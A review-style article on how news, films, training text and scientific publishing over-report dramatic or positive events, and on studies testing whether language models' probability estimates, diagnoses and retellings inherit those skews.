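Comparing news coverage with official death counts can show whether news leans towards disaster. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The causes were the 12 leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, and together they accounted for 76% of US deaths that year.

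Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths on the list but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half of it. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. The three outlets divided their coverage among the causes in much the same way, despite their political differences.

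Acisu (2025) describes the team's counting method in *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a methods document with the same title as the article. The team counted an article only if it mentioned a cause of death several times, which removed most passing references. It did not have to report a death, so a story about insulin prices counted towards diabetes. When the team repeated the searches on more than 200 US news sources, cancer and COVID-19 received somewhat more coverage and terrorism slightly less, but the overall picture was similar.

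The terrorism figure is the most striking but the least stable, because it rests on only 16 deaths. Another 16 would have roughly halved it even if the newspaper had printed the same articles. The search also included articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the deaths were only those in the United States. The homicide figure has a milder mismatch, because the search terms included "assault" and "domestic violence", which are often not fatal. The figures for heart disease and cancer are more stable, since they compare a very large number of deaths with a small share of coverage.

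In *Death in the news*, Isch describes a longer study that found the same pattern by counting articles and deaths for 14 risks from 1999 to 2020. The data covered 823,406 articles from major US outlets, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. By the formula above, the reporting ratio for homicide against heart disease is therefore about 100. Changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

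Isch also scored the tone of the articles and found that those about sensational risks were more negative and threatening than those about chronic illness, which were closer to neutral. A model trained on such articles could learn to overestimate how common violent deaths are and also to describe them in grim terms.

Our World in Data's explanation resembles Gordon and Van Durme's. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another such death is not news. Readers are also more likely to click on a story about a victim with a name and a face, and publishers need the traffic.

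### Films and a training collection

Fiction writers have even less reason to match mortality statistics. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) used keywords to sort film deaths by cause, based on descriptions in Cinemorgue, a fan-written wiki. Heart disease accounted for about 1% of film deaths, compared with 19.6% of US deaths in 2021. Suicide accounted for 3.9% of film deaths and 1.4% of real ones.

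The study's other main claim, that films over-represent accidents, conflicts with its own figures, which put accidents at 2.1% of film deaths and 6.4% of real ones. A bigger problem is that 92.4% of the film deaths were classified as "other". Many of these were probably killings, but the study did not break the category down, so it gives no reliable estimate of how much films exaggerate violence. The keywords may also have missed some accidents and heart attacks, but the shortage of heart disease in films is so large that it would remain even if many deaths were misclassified.

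In *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), Hansen, Andersen and colleagues searched RedPajama for mentions of 18 diseases and checked whether terms for race or gender appeared within 50 words on either side. RedPajama is an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) built to mirror the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model.

Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those racial terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% to white people, who make up about 58%. Male terms made up 56% of the gender terms. These counts show reporting bias in the kind of text that developers use. They don't measure a lean towards alarm, because they record which groups are mentioned near a disease and not how severe the disease is.

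Hansen and colleagues offer a social form of Grice's principle as one explanation. If writers treat white as the default, they mention a patient's race mainly when the patient is not white. Another possibility is that "black" is also a colour, and a keyword search doesn't distinguish the two uses. "White" has the same problem, so the direction of the resulting error is unclear.

### Science favours success, and medicine also favours rarity

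Scientific papers have a different bias, because journals are more likely to publish studies whose results support the hypothesis. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives in Registered Reports plausibly explain some of the difference.

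In medicine, *Balancing the Positives and Negatives* (2026) cites findings that only 53% of completed trials are ever published and that trials with positive results are 2.69 times as likely to be published. At that ratio, an even split between positive and negative trials would become a published record that is 73% positive. The skew is larger for antidepressants. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* (2026) recounts an analysis in which 94% of the trials looked positive in the published literature, but only 51% did when the US Food and Drug Administration analysed them. Positive trials would have to be about 15 times as likely to be published for selective publication alone to produce that gap, but selective emphasis within papers can also make a weak result look positive.

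The bias toward positive findings doesn't always shrink as a field grows. *Research integrity and transparency in CAM journals* (2026) found that 81% of articles in four complementary medicine journals reported positive findings, up from 49% in an earlier analysis.

Publication bias pushes text towards the claim that something has an effect, which can be reassuring or alarming depending on the subject. A positive result is good news for patients if the hypothesis is that a drug works, but alarming if the hypothesis is that a chemical causes cancer.

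Case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, have traditionally focused on the rare and exceptional, as *Medical case reports in the age of genomic medicine* notes. Editors' selection adds a second bias. According to *Writing case reports for ecancer*, editors look for new diseases, unusual presentations and previously unreported complications, though rarity alone is not enough. Few editors would want another report of a condition that has already been reported many times unless it had a clear message.

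Treatment in these reports nevertheless tends to succeed. *The clinical case report*, a review of the format, cites one study in which only 5% of case reports in the *Lancet* described treatment failures, and another in which 99.1% of 435 dental case reports had a clearly positive outcome. A model that had learned only from case reports might therefore guess a diagnosis that is too rare and too severe, but also predict too good a recovery for the same patient.

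### The lean depends on the genre

Gordon and Van Durme also found favourable events that people over-report. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. "Won the academy award" appeared more than three times as often as "nominated for the academy award". Together with the scientific literature, these examples show that reporting bias does not always favour bad news, but a few phrases can't establish that text in general leans positive.

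Reporting bias probably varies by genre. Peter Attia's *What really matters for reducing your risk of death* applied Our World in Data's comparison of causes of death and media coverage to what Attia's health website published in 2023. The site aims to cover risks that readers can reduce, and it published nothing on homicide or terrorism.

Newspapers treat causes of death differently in obituaries than in news reports. When Our World in Data's team excluded articles that mentioned a cause only once, the small shares for stroke, cancer, Alzheimer's disease and some other illnesses became even smaller. Acisu attributes this mostly to obituaries, which name the cause of death without discussing it. The published comparison therefore leaves out much of the text in which newspapers record ordinary deaths. A model writing an obituary would do better to follow other obituaries than crime reports.

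Reporting bias could affect how a model fills in the accountant's three missing years. A local newspaper would report a suspension, and her employer's website would announce a prize, but few people would write about three years of tax returns. The model may therefore invent a suspension if it treats the prompt as the start of a news story, or a prize if it treats the prompt as a professional profile. Because both genres under-report ordinary years, the model's fabrications could be too eventful without being consistently alarming.

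### People who read the same news

Humans also learn about many dangers through the media, and psychologists have long argued about whether this distorts their estimates of how common those dangers are. In the classic study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon to compare pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose stroke as the more likely cause. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as common as strokes.

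Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of a local newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although homicide was 23% less common. They concluded that people overestimated sensational causes of death, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke. They suggested that unrepresentative news coverage was one reason.

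Lichtenstein and colleagues' participants also overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones in general. Costello and Watts showed that random error can produce this pattern without any influence from the media. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of drama by fitting a curve to the estimates and noting which causes lay above or below it, but they did not test the difference statistically.

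In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) ran such a test on the original data and on two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. Pachur ranked the causes by true frequency, coverage and estimated frequency, then checked whether dramatic causes had moved up the ranking, controlling for how common each cause was.

Dramatic causes moved up in media coverage in all three datasets, although one of the two tests on the German data gave only weak evidence. In people's estimates, they moved up only in the 1978 data. Pachur calculated that, across the three datasets, the estimates were about seven times as probable if drama had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 7).

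This does not prove that people are unbiased. When Pachur added eight datasets that had measured only estimates, the Bayes factors still favoured no effect but were inconclusive. People tended to overestimate causes rated as more dramatic, and although this association was small, its 95% interval excluded zero. Rankings can also miss large errors, because someone who overestimates deaths from tornadoes tenfold may still rank them correctly. The safest conclusion is that the distortion in the media is large and consistent, while any matching distortion in people's judgements is small and hard to reproduce.

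Pachur also found that the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among those they knew predicted their estimates in all three datasets, even after accounting for true frequency. Media coverage did so only in the 1978 data. People may therefore give more weight to their social circle than to media coverage, and their social circle also tracked the true frequencies somewhat better. These are correlations, so they don't prove that people estimate this way.

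A language model has no social circle from which to estimate frequencies. But besides crime reports, its training text is likely to include mortality tables, medical textbooks and obituaries, and the model might learn to rely on these when asked how common something is.

### What counts of text cannot show

These counts don't show that a model trained on the text inherits its biases. A model predicts what comes next in a particular context, so the overall number of articles about murder matters less than what usually follows text like the prompt. Models can also learn ordinary facts that nobody states directly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Similarly, someone who writes that a driver hit a tree "but wasn't hurt" implies that such crashes often cause injuries. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger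 octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models can overcome at least some reporting bias about the colours of objects.

Hansen and colleagues compared their counts with cases of each disease that GPT-4 had written, with mixed results. The text slightly over-represented Black patients with hypertension, and GPT-4 greatly over-represented them. The text under-represented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, but GPT-4 over-represented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or through intermediate ideas such as poverty.

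OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for the text the model learned from. GPT-4 was also trained further after pretraining. Even a perfect match between the counts and its answers would therefore not show how much of the lean came from the text.

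## Tests of what models take to be likely

A language model can treat an event as likely in two senses. It gives every possible piece of text a probability, which governs what it writes, and when asked, it can also state how often the event happens. These can differ. For example, a model might correctly answer that regulators suspend very few accountants and still put a suspension in an accountant's biography, because suspensions are more common in written biographies of accountants than among accountants in general.

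### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested text probabilities with pairs of short sentences. Swapping the two participants makes the event impossible in some pairs ("The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher") and merely unlikely in others ("The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny").

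For most of the models, a sentence's score was the sum of the log-probabilities of each word given the words before it, which is the log-probability that the model would write the whole sentence. A model passed a pair if the plausible version scored higher, so guessing would pass half the pairs. All five models had only been pretrained, so later tuning could not have affected the results.

The models passed 93% to 98% of the pairs with an impossible version, but only 74% to 84% of those with an unlikely one. People's average ratings passed 100% of the first kind and 95% of the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), still passed 84%.

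Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may explain the gap, by leading a model to give likely and unlikely events similar probabilities. Impossible events hardly appear in text, so the model correctly gives them low probabilities.

However, they did not count how often such events appear in the training text, and descriptions of boys tutoring nannies are probably not common in published writing. They also suggest a grammatical explanation. A laptop can't buy anything, which makes the roles in the first pair obvious, but either a nanny or a boy can tutor. The scores of a sentence and its reversed version were strongly correlated, at 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the model and the type of pair, so the scores depended heavily on which words appeared and much less on who did what. The frequency of the verb had no significant effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that models favour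 murders because "murdered" is a common word.

A model that confuses likely with unlikely events doesn't necessarily favor severe ones. Only one of the five models preferred "The lion chased the tour-guide" to "The tour-guide chased the lion". The other four chose the second sentence, which describes a less likely but also less frightening event.

### Colour as a test of scale

Tests on the colours of objects show how models handle the over-reporting of unusual facts in general, because colours don't differ in severity. For *The World of an Octopus*, crowdworkers rated how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The models tested, which had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, matched the frequency of colours in text more closely than they matched the crowdworkers'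 ratings.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on much larger models, asking them to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For objects with one typical colour, always choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. After seeing five worked examples, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 20% and the largest 82%. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 81%. Across all the objects, the correlation of PaLM's answers with human judgements rose from 0.53 to 0.66 as the model grew, while the correlation of its answers with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

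Scale therefore helped these models recover ordinary facts from skewed text, but the prompt may have helped too. Liu and colleagues note that a model may learn what "most" implies, and that writers may rarely use the word alongside unusual colours. Someone writing a story about a banana doesn't give the model the cue that "most" provides. Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM was right only 53% of the time, not much more often than the book counts. Both studies predate today's chatbots, which are larger and have had much more tuning.

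### Stated rates and single answers

The benchmark in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of asking a model about the same frequency. It uses facts about the US population from ten large datasets on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. One way is to ask, for example, whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and record the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". The other is to ask for the probability directly, with a list of ranges to choose from.

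A score of 100 meant a model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the official data, and 0 meant they were no better than simple guessing. On questions that described people by one characteristic, the best model scored 22 when the researchers used its answer probabilities and 41 when they asked for the rate directly. With two to five characteristics, the best scores were 17 and 33, respectively.

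So models do better when asked for a rate than when their answers have to reproduce it. The same estimate could lead to both results. A model that correctly estimated that 10% of 16-year-olds had used marijuana could still give nearly all the probability to "no", the more likely answer about any one of them, and it would then score close to 0.

The direct estimates were still poor. On a subset of the harder questions, someone who knew only the overall average and gave it for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that if this score were treated as zero, every model they tested would score close to 0, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Letting GPT-4.1 search the web did not help on 11 tasks where it had previously scored 0. Further training to follow instructions improved some models and made others worse, with no large change overall.

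The benchmark's score uses the absolute difference between the model's figure and the official one, so it can't show whether the errors lean towards severity. The crime questions are about the sex and race of people arrested, so they don't test whether models overestimate how common violent crime is.

### Depression scores without severe cases

Depression questionnaires have a severity scale and national figures to compare with. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four inexpensive models to complete the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey scored from 0 to 24. Each prompt described a person by race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and instructed the model to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms for such a person.

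The national survey Keough used for comparison does not identify transgender adults, so the main comparison covers the 14,400 responses for people described as cisgender.

| PHQ-8 score | US adults | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 77.1% | 26.5% |
| 5–9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| 10–19 | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| 20–24 (severe) | 0.6% | 0% |

The average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check. Doctors commonly consider treatment at a score of 10, which 18.2% of the simulated people reached, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Yet none of the simulated people had severe depression, when about 85 would have had it at the national rate.

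Keough found that the models avoided both ends of the answer scale. They chose the lowest answer to a question 33.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% in the survey, and the highest 0.9%, compared with 3.9%. This doesn't fit a preference for dramatic cases, which should have made severe depression too common as well. More than three-quarters of adults have scores of 0 to 4, so avoiding both extremes raises the average through the floor effect.

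The pull towards the middle describes some of the four models better than others. Gemini-3-Flash gave half its simulated people scores of 4 or below but put 23.6% at or above the treatment threshold, the largest share of any model.

Some of the excess may also come from the comparison with the general public, because the prompts resembled a medical screening, and people at screenings tend to report more symptoms. When Keough compared the responses with those of primary-care patients, about half the excess remained. The lack of severe cases is weaker evidence than the high averages, because each model answered repeatedly for the same described person, and those answers should vary less than those of thousands of different people. All 16 severe scores in the full set of 28,800 responses were for people described as transgender, a group with no national figure for comparison.

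### Risk estimates beside those of experts

For many risks there are no official rates, so researchers compare models' estimates with experts' instead. Three such comparisons in cybersecurity differ in direction.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) used panels of simulated experts to estimate the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from an AI system of a given ability. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the cases in the same order as human experts but gave consistently higher estimates, on average about 13 percentage points above those of one human panel. The largest gap was on a task that the human experts had flagged as easier than its official difficulty measure implied. The models estimated 51% to 61% for that task, and the humans estimated 30% to 39%.

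In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), models estimated the probabilities that make up the risk of a ransomware attack on smaller firms. Their estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But they were closer to the more conservative experts' estimates, and the paper warns that the resulting estimate of total risk may be too low. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated security risks lower than human professionals did across 18 questions, although the two sets of ratings were correlated.

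Experts can be wrong too, so none of these gaps is necessarily an error by the models. The studies also used different models, questions and experts. They don't support a general claim that models exaggerate danger, even within one field.

Forecasts of armed conflict can eventually be checked against events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that models' behaviour varied with how much media attention a country received, as one would expect if news coverage shaped their priors. But the study had no access to the models' training data, so it could not establish the cause. A simple statistical model that used past counts of events and deaths did about twice as well as any of the language models.

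Models that have to learn a rate from experience may underweight rare events. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models and people made repeated choices between a safer option and a riskier one. Both usually chose the riskier option when a rare bad outcome made it worse on average, and the safer option when a rare good outcome made the riskier one better on average. In most cases the models' choices were more extreme than people's. These tasks provide little evidence about what models learned from news stories, but they show that models don't always overweight rare outcomes.

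### Rare diseases

Case reports over-represent rare conditions, so a model that learned from them might diagnose rare diseases too often. Researchers testing rare-disease diagnosis have mostly looked for cases where models miss these diseases.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of clinical findings from real patients and asked for the five most likely diseases. The models' first guesses were much worse for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The first guess of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right in 39.2% of cases of the less rare diseases and 4.6% of cases of the rarest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model, scored 49.5% and 22.4% when it used extended reasoning.

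At least some of the rarest cases could be diagnosed from the findings. A simple program that compared each patient's findings with published disease profiles got 25.6% of them right, although this fell to 5.2% under a stricter control for overlap between the profiles and the patients' records. The models may have had difficulty because the rarest diseases also appear least often in text. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that were about equally common in text, the gap largely remained, but they had too few such pairs to rule this explanation out.

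*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on hospital notes, which contain far more irrelevant detail than a typical test case. The 145 patients each had at least one rare disease, and they averaged about 128 recorded findings. The models had to list the ten most likely rare diseases for each patient. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, listed 40% of the diseases the patients had, and the worst listed 23%.

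Every patient in both tests had a rare disease, so neither test could measure how often a model wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in someone with a common illness. Eiz AlDin and colleagues also asked only for rare diseases, so a model could not suggest a common one.

A model can miss most rare diseases and still diagnose them too often. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a model finds 4 of them. If it also diagnoses a rare disease in 1% of the other 9,990 patients, it makes about 100 false diagnoses and 6 misses. Its net lean toward rare diseases is then (100 − 6)/106, or 0.89. A test that included only the rare-disease patients would show the 6 misses but none of the false diagnoses, so measuring the lean requires a sample with a realistic mix of common and rare illnesses.

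### Predicting the results of experiments

Publication bias similarly raises the question of whether models predict effects in experiments that found none. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), a model-based system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between experiments, and those on complex social issues such as ethnicity and social norms were especially difficult to predict.

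Published experiments usually report an effect, so a model's overall accuracy in predicting their results can't show whether it expects too many effects. In Scheel and colleagues' samples of psychology papers, a model that always predicted support for the first hypothesis would be right about nearly all the ordinary papers but wrong about more than half of the Registered Reports. Testing models on Registered Reports that were not in their training data would therefore be more informative. The useful comparison would be between how often they predict an effect when the study found none and how often they predict no effect when the study found one.

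### From a known probability to words

Two studies of probability words show that an exaggerated sentence doesn't always start from an exaggerated belief. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 numerical estimates of an event's probability. The models had to describe that probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The prompt contained the numbers, so the models did not need a prior of their own.

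Compared with the ranges that experts assign to these phrases, all nine models overstated the probability on average. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only 0.01, and its typical error in either direction was 0.08. Most of the others had typical errors between 0.24 and 0.41. The true probabilities were spread evenly from 5% to 95%, so a floor effect can't explain the overstatement. The models' choices did not improve when they were given the most likely value directly and didn't have to work it out from the list.

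The events included floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions, as well as good restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. If models exaggerated dangers in particular, their descriptions should have changed with the stakes. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no such consistent effect, although the subject influenced some models' choices in less regular ways.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that models and people attach to such words and found a mismatch in the other direction. Models tend to use "unlikely" for higher probabilities than human readers assume. Readers may therefore be too reassured when a model says side effects are unlikely, and too pessimistic when it says recovery is unlikely. Words such as "likely" showed a smaller mismatch in the same direction. The two studies used different tasks and different human standards, so they don't settle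 which way a typical reader will be misled, but both show that a model can start with the right number and still give the reader the wrong impression.

### Rates and stories

None of these studies tests models directly on how often people die of different causes. The obvious test would be to give a model the pairs of causes that Lichtenstein and colleagues gave their participants in 1978 and compare its answers with current death counts. A model might do well simply because its training text included mortality tables or discussions of the original experiment. Recall would help less if the questions covered less familiar places and years.

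*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a method that would add to such a test. The model estimates the probability of an outcome twice, once with a recent example of that outcome and once without, and the method measures how far the example moves the estimate. If one report of a plane crash raised a model's estimate of deaths from crashes more than one report of a stroke raised its estimate of deaths from strokes, the model would be giving extra weight to dramatic events.

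Even if a model's stated rates were all accurate, they would not show what it invents when nobody asks for a rate. To test this, a researcher could ask a model how many accountants in a thousand are suspended over a given period, then have it fill in that period in a thousand accountants' biographies. Suppose the true figure is 2, the model estimates 2, and 60 of its biographies contain a suspension. Its fabrications would lean heavily towards severity even though its stated belief was accurate, so correcting its knowledge of the rate would not help. If it had estimated 60, the lean could come from the belief itself. The same comparison would work for deaths. The model would first estimate how many people die of each cause, then invent a death for a news report, an obituary and a novel.

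## Tests of what models keep and add when retelling

When a model summarises or retells a text, researchers can check every detail of its output against the original. Leaving details out is selection, which differs from fabrication because everything that remains may still be true, but it can also mislead. If the accountant's file contains one complaint and nine letters of thanks, a summary that mentions only the complaint contains no false statements but gives a poor impression of her. A second model that is given only this summary can't correct the impression, and might invent details about her career that fit it.

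### How a transmission chain works

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains. One person reads a short story and rewrites it from memory, the next person does the same with that version, and so on. They list the details in the original story and count how many remain in each version.

People often pass on bad news better than other news. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 chains of three people each, using three stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Participants passed on more of a story if that detail was negative or threatening, but a disgusting detail made no clear difference. Another 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories online. They were more willing to share the negative version than its neutral counterpart, but they were not reliably more willing to share the threatening version.

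### Bad news in ChatGPT's summaries

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran similar chains with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They took their material from five earlier experiments with people and registered their predictions in advance. The prompt asked ChatGPT to summarise a story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They then gave ChatGPT its own summary with the same prompt, and did the same with the new summary, so each chain had three steps. Each experiment had five chains.

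In the table, β is the estimated difference between the proportions of two kinds of detail that survived. A β of 0.117 means ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones.

| Details ChatGPT kept more often | Compared with | β |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | Inconsistent with them | 0.058 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.117 |
| Social | Non-social | 0.321 |
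| Threatening | Negative or neutral | 0.523 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | Other details in invented myths | 0.076 |

The negative and positive details came from a story about a girl flying to Australia, who sits near a man with a nasty cold but is also upgraded to business class. The social details included a student's affair with a professor. Gossip like this accounted for most of the advantage of social details. Because the gossip was mostly negative, some of that advantage may have come from a preference for bad news.

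The threat result is by far the largest, but the task probably explains much of it. ChatGPT received a consumer report rather than a story, with statements meant to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. One statement warned that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles, and another described how the company customised the shoe. A good adviser would keep the warning, because leaving it out could do more harm than leaving out the statement about customisation. When Acerbi and Stubbersfield left out the threats, ChatGPT still kept a larger share of negative statements than neutral ones, but the difference was only about 7 percentage points.

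Most of the change happened in the first step, so a single summary is enough to produce these biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute them to the training text, which contains a lot of the kinds of content people prefer to pass on. However, they did not vary the training or the prompt, and OpenAI had already tuned this version of ChatGPT using human ratings, which may also have contributed. If people are not especially keen to share threats online, as Acerbi's earlier experiment suggests, it is also less clear why training on online text would make a model favour them so strongly, although stated willingness to share is only a rough guide to what people post.

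The evidence is also narrow because it comes from one old model, one prompt and very few stories. The five chains in each experiment varied little, which shows that ChatGPT treats a given story consistently, but not that it would treat other stories the same way. For example, ChatGPT might keep the nasty cold because it matters more to the plot than the better seat.

### When the source is ambiguous

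The story about the flight also contained ambiguous details. In one, a man takes an old woman's bag and could be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively (β = 0.183), as people had in the original experiment.

This result bears more directly on fabrication than the others. A summary that calls the man a thief asserts a crime that the source left open, while one that keeps the nasty cold only repeats what the source stated. Similarly, if the accountant's file says that she "left the firm after a review", a model might write that the firm dismissed her, that she moved on to a better job, or simply that she left.

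Whether the negative reading is an error depends on the reference distribution. In real airports, men who pick up old women's bags are probably helping more often than stealing. But a writer who meant that a man was helping would usually say that he "carried" the bag, so "took" is weak evidence of theft. The request for a shorter text may also matter, since "stole her bag" is shorter than a sentence that allows both meanings. A better test would vary the verb and include a prompt that asks the model to preserve any uncertainty. If the model stopped adding thefts under that prompt, the pressure to shorten would be a better explanation than a bias toward negative readings of strangers.

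More recently, *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined how models interpret ambiguous social situations that users describe. The models rarely preserved the uncertainty. Some followed the user's framing, and others replaced it with a different but equally certain account. Even hedged answers often supported a single conclusion. The direction of a model's errors may therefore depend partly on the user, because a model that follows the framing will match its interpretation to the user's worry or hope.

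To measure direction, researchers have to classify each interpretation, and the rule they choose can skew the result. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) sorts the assumptions in models' explanations into positive, negative and neutral, and counts an explanation as negative if it contains any negative element. "She was stressed but wanted to help you" therefore counts as negative despite the kind motive. This rule is reasonable for finding explanations that might upset someone, but it makes the negative share larger than it would be if mixed explanations had their own category.

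### Longer chains and newer models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors, meaning states towards which texts drift wherever they start. They gave six models 20 texts written by people and ran chains of 50 steps. For each property of a text, such as how positive it is, they fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

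If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value towards *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. Both move towards an attractor at 0.5, which has a strength of 0.8.

Toxicity, which here means rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell almost to zero. Positivity depended on the task. Its spread stayed much the same when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, but the attractor was significantly more positive when they had to continue the text or take inspiration from it. These looser tasks also produced stronger attractors overall.

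The results also depended on the model. The attractor for Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, was less positive than those of four of the other five models. Both Llama models also tended to end with two clusters of texts, one more positive than the other, a split that an average would hide. However, neither property measures severity, since a polite text can report a massacre, and software that scores positivity from a text's words may give a high score to an affectionate obituary.

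In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They prompted it to share the important parts of a message with the next AI agent, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text.

When the model retold a news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, only about 34% of the article's 26 listed details survived, and its length fell from about 195 words to 50. The model mostly deleted material without inventing replacements. Hedges were among the first details to disappear, so a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could become a flat statement that it would. But in ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to absolute, certainty converged on about 4.4 out of 10, as the tentative texts became firmer and the overconfident ones became milder.

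To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to a new city. After 100 steps, they asked the model to share the message with a human reader. The table shows how often each post kept its original main emotion, as judged by a language model.

| Original emotion | After 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
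| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

During the chain, the three negative posts rose by 0.8 to 3.1 points on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, while the two positive posts fell by at most 0.25 points. Floor and ceiling effects explain some of this. But random changes of equal size would have moved the two groups by similar amounts, so the larger rise in the negative posts suggests that the model also tends to move away from negative emotion.

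The request to write for a human reader then changed anxiety and anger far more than the previous 100 steps had. Most of the anxious posts (55%) became mainly hopeful, as did 37% of the angry ones. A hopeful version of an anxious post attributes a feeling to its writer that the post did not express, which is a fabrication in the direction of reassurance. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader triggers habits the model learned when it was trained to be helpful, but they did not test this. The same request barely changed the number of facts kept in the library article.

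Other results showed the opposite pattern. An excited post containing words such as "thrilled" and "terrified" began as clearly positive but ended slightly negative, perhaps because the model removed the happy context and kept the fear. The model also did not always keep threats much more often than other ideas. In a text with four competing arguments about a controversial campus speaker, it kept 29% of the ideas in the argument about physical danger and 27% of those in the argument for free speech, a far smaller gap than the one between threats and other details in the consumer reports.

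The later studies mostly show tone drifting towards the neutral or the positive. They don't show that newer models have lost ChatGPT's preference for negative details, because they used different texts and prompts and measured tone rather than which details were kept. For example, a summary can keep the warning about sprained ankles and still express it calmly. Rerunning the five original experiments on current models, with several prompts, would show whether they still prefer negative details.

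The wording of the prompt matters in such a test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of simulations that use language models in place of people, reran an earlier telephone-game study in which the instructions told models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, similarly found that restrictive prompts and lower temperatures reduced distortion. These results concern how much a text changes rather than the direction of the changes, but a prompt that prevents most changes will also hide most of any tendency to change the text in a particular direction.

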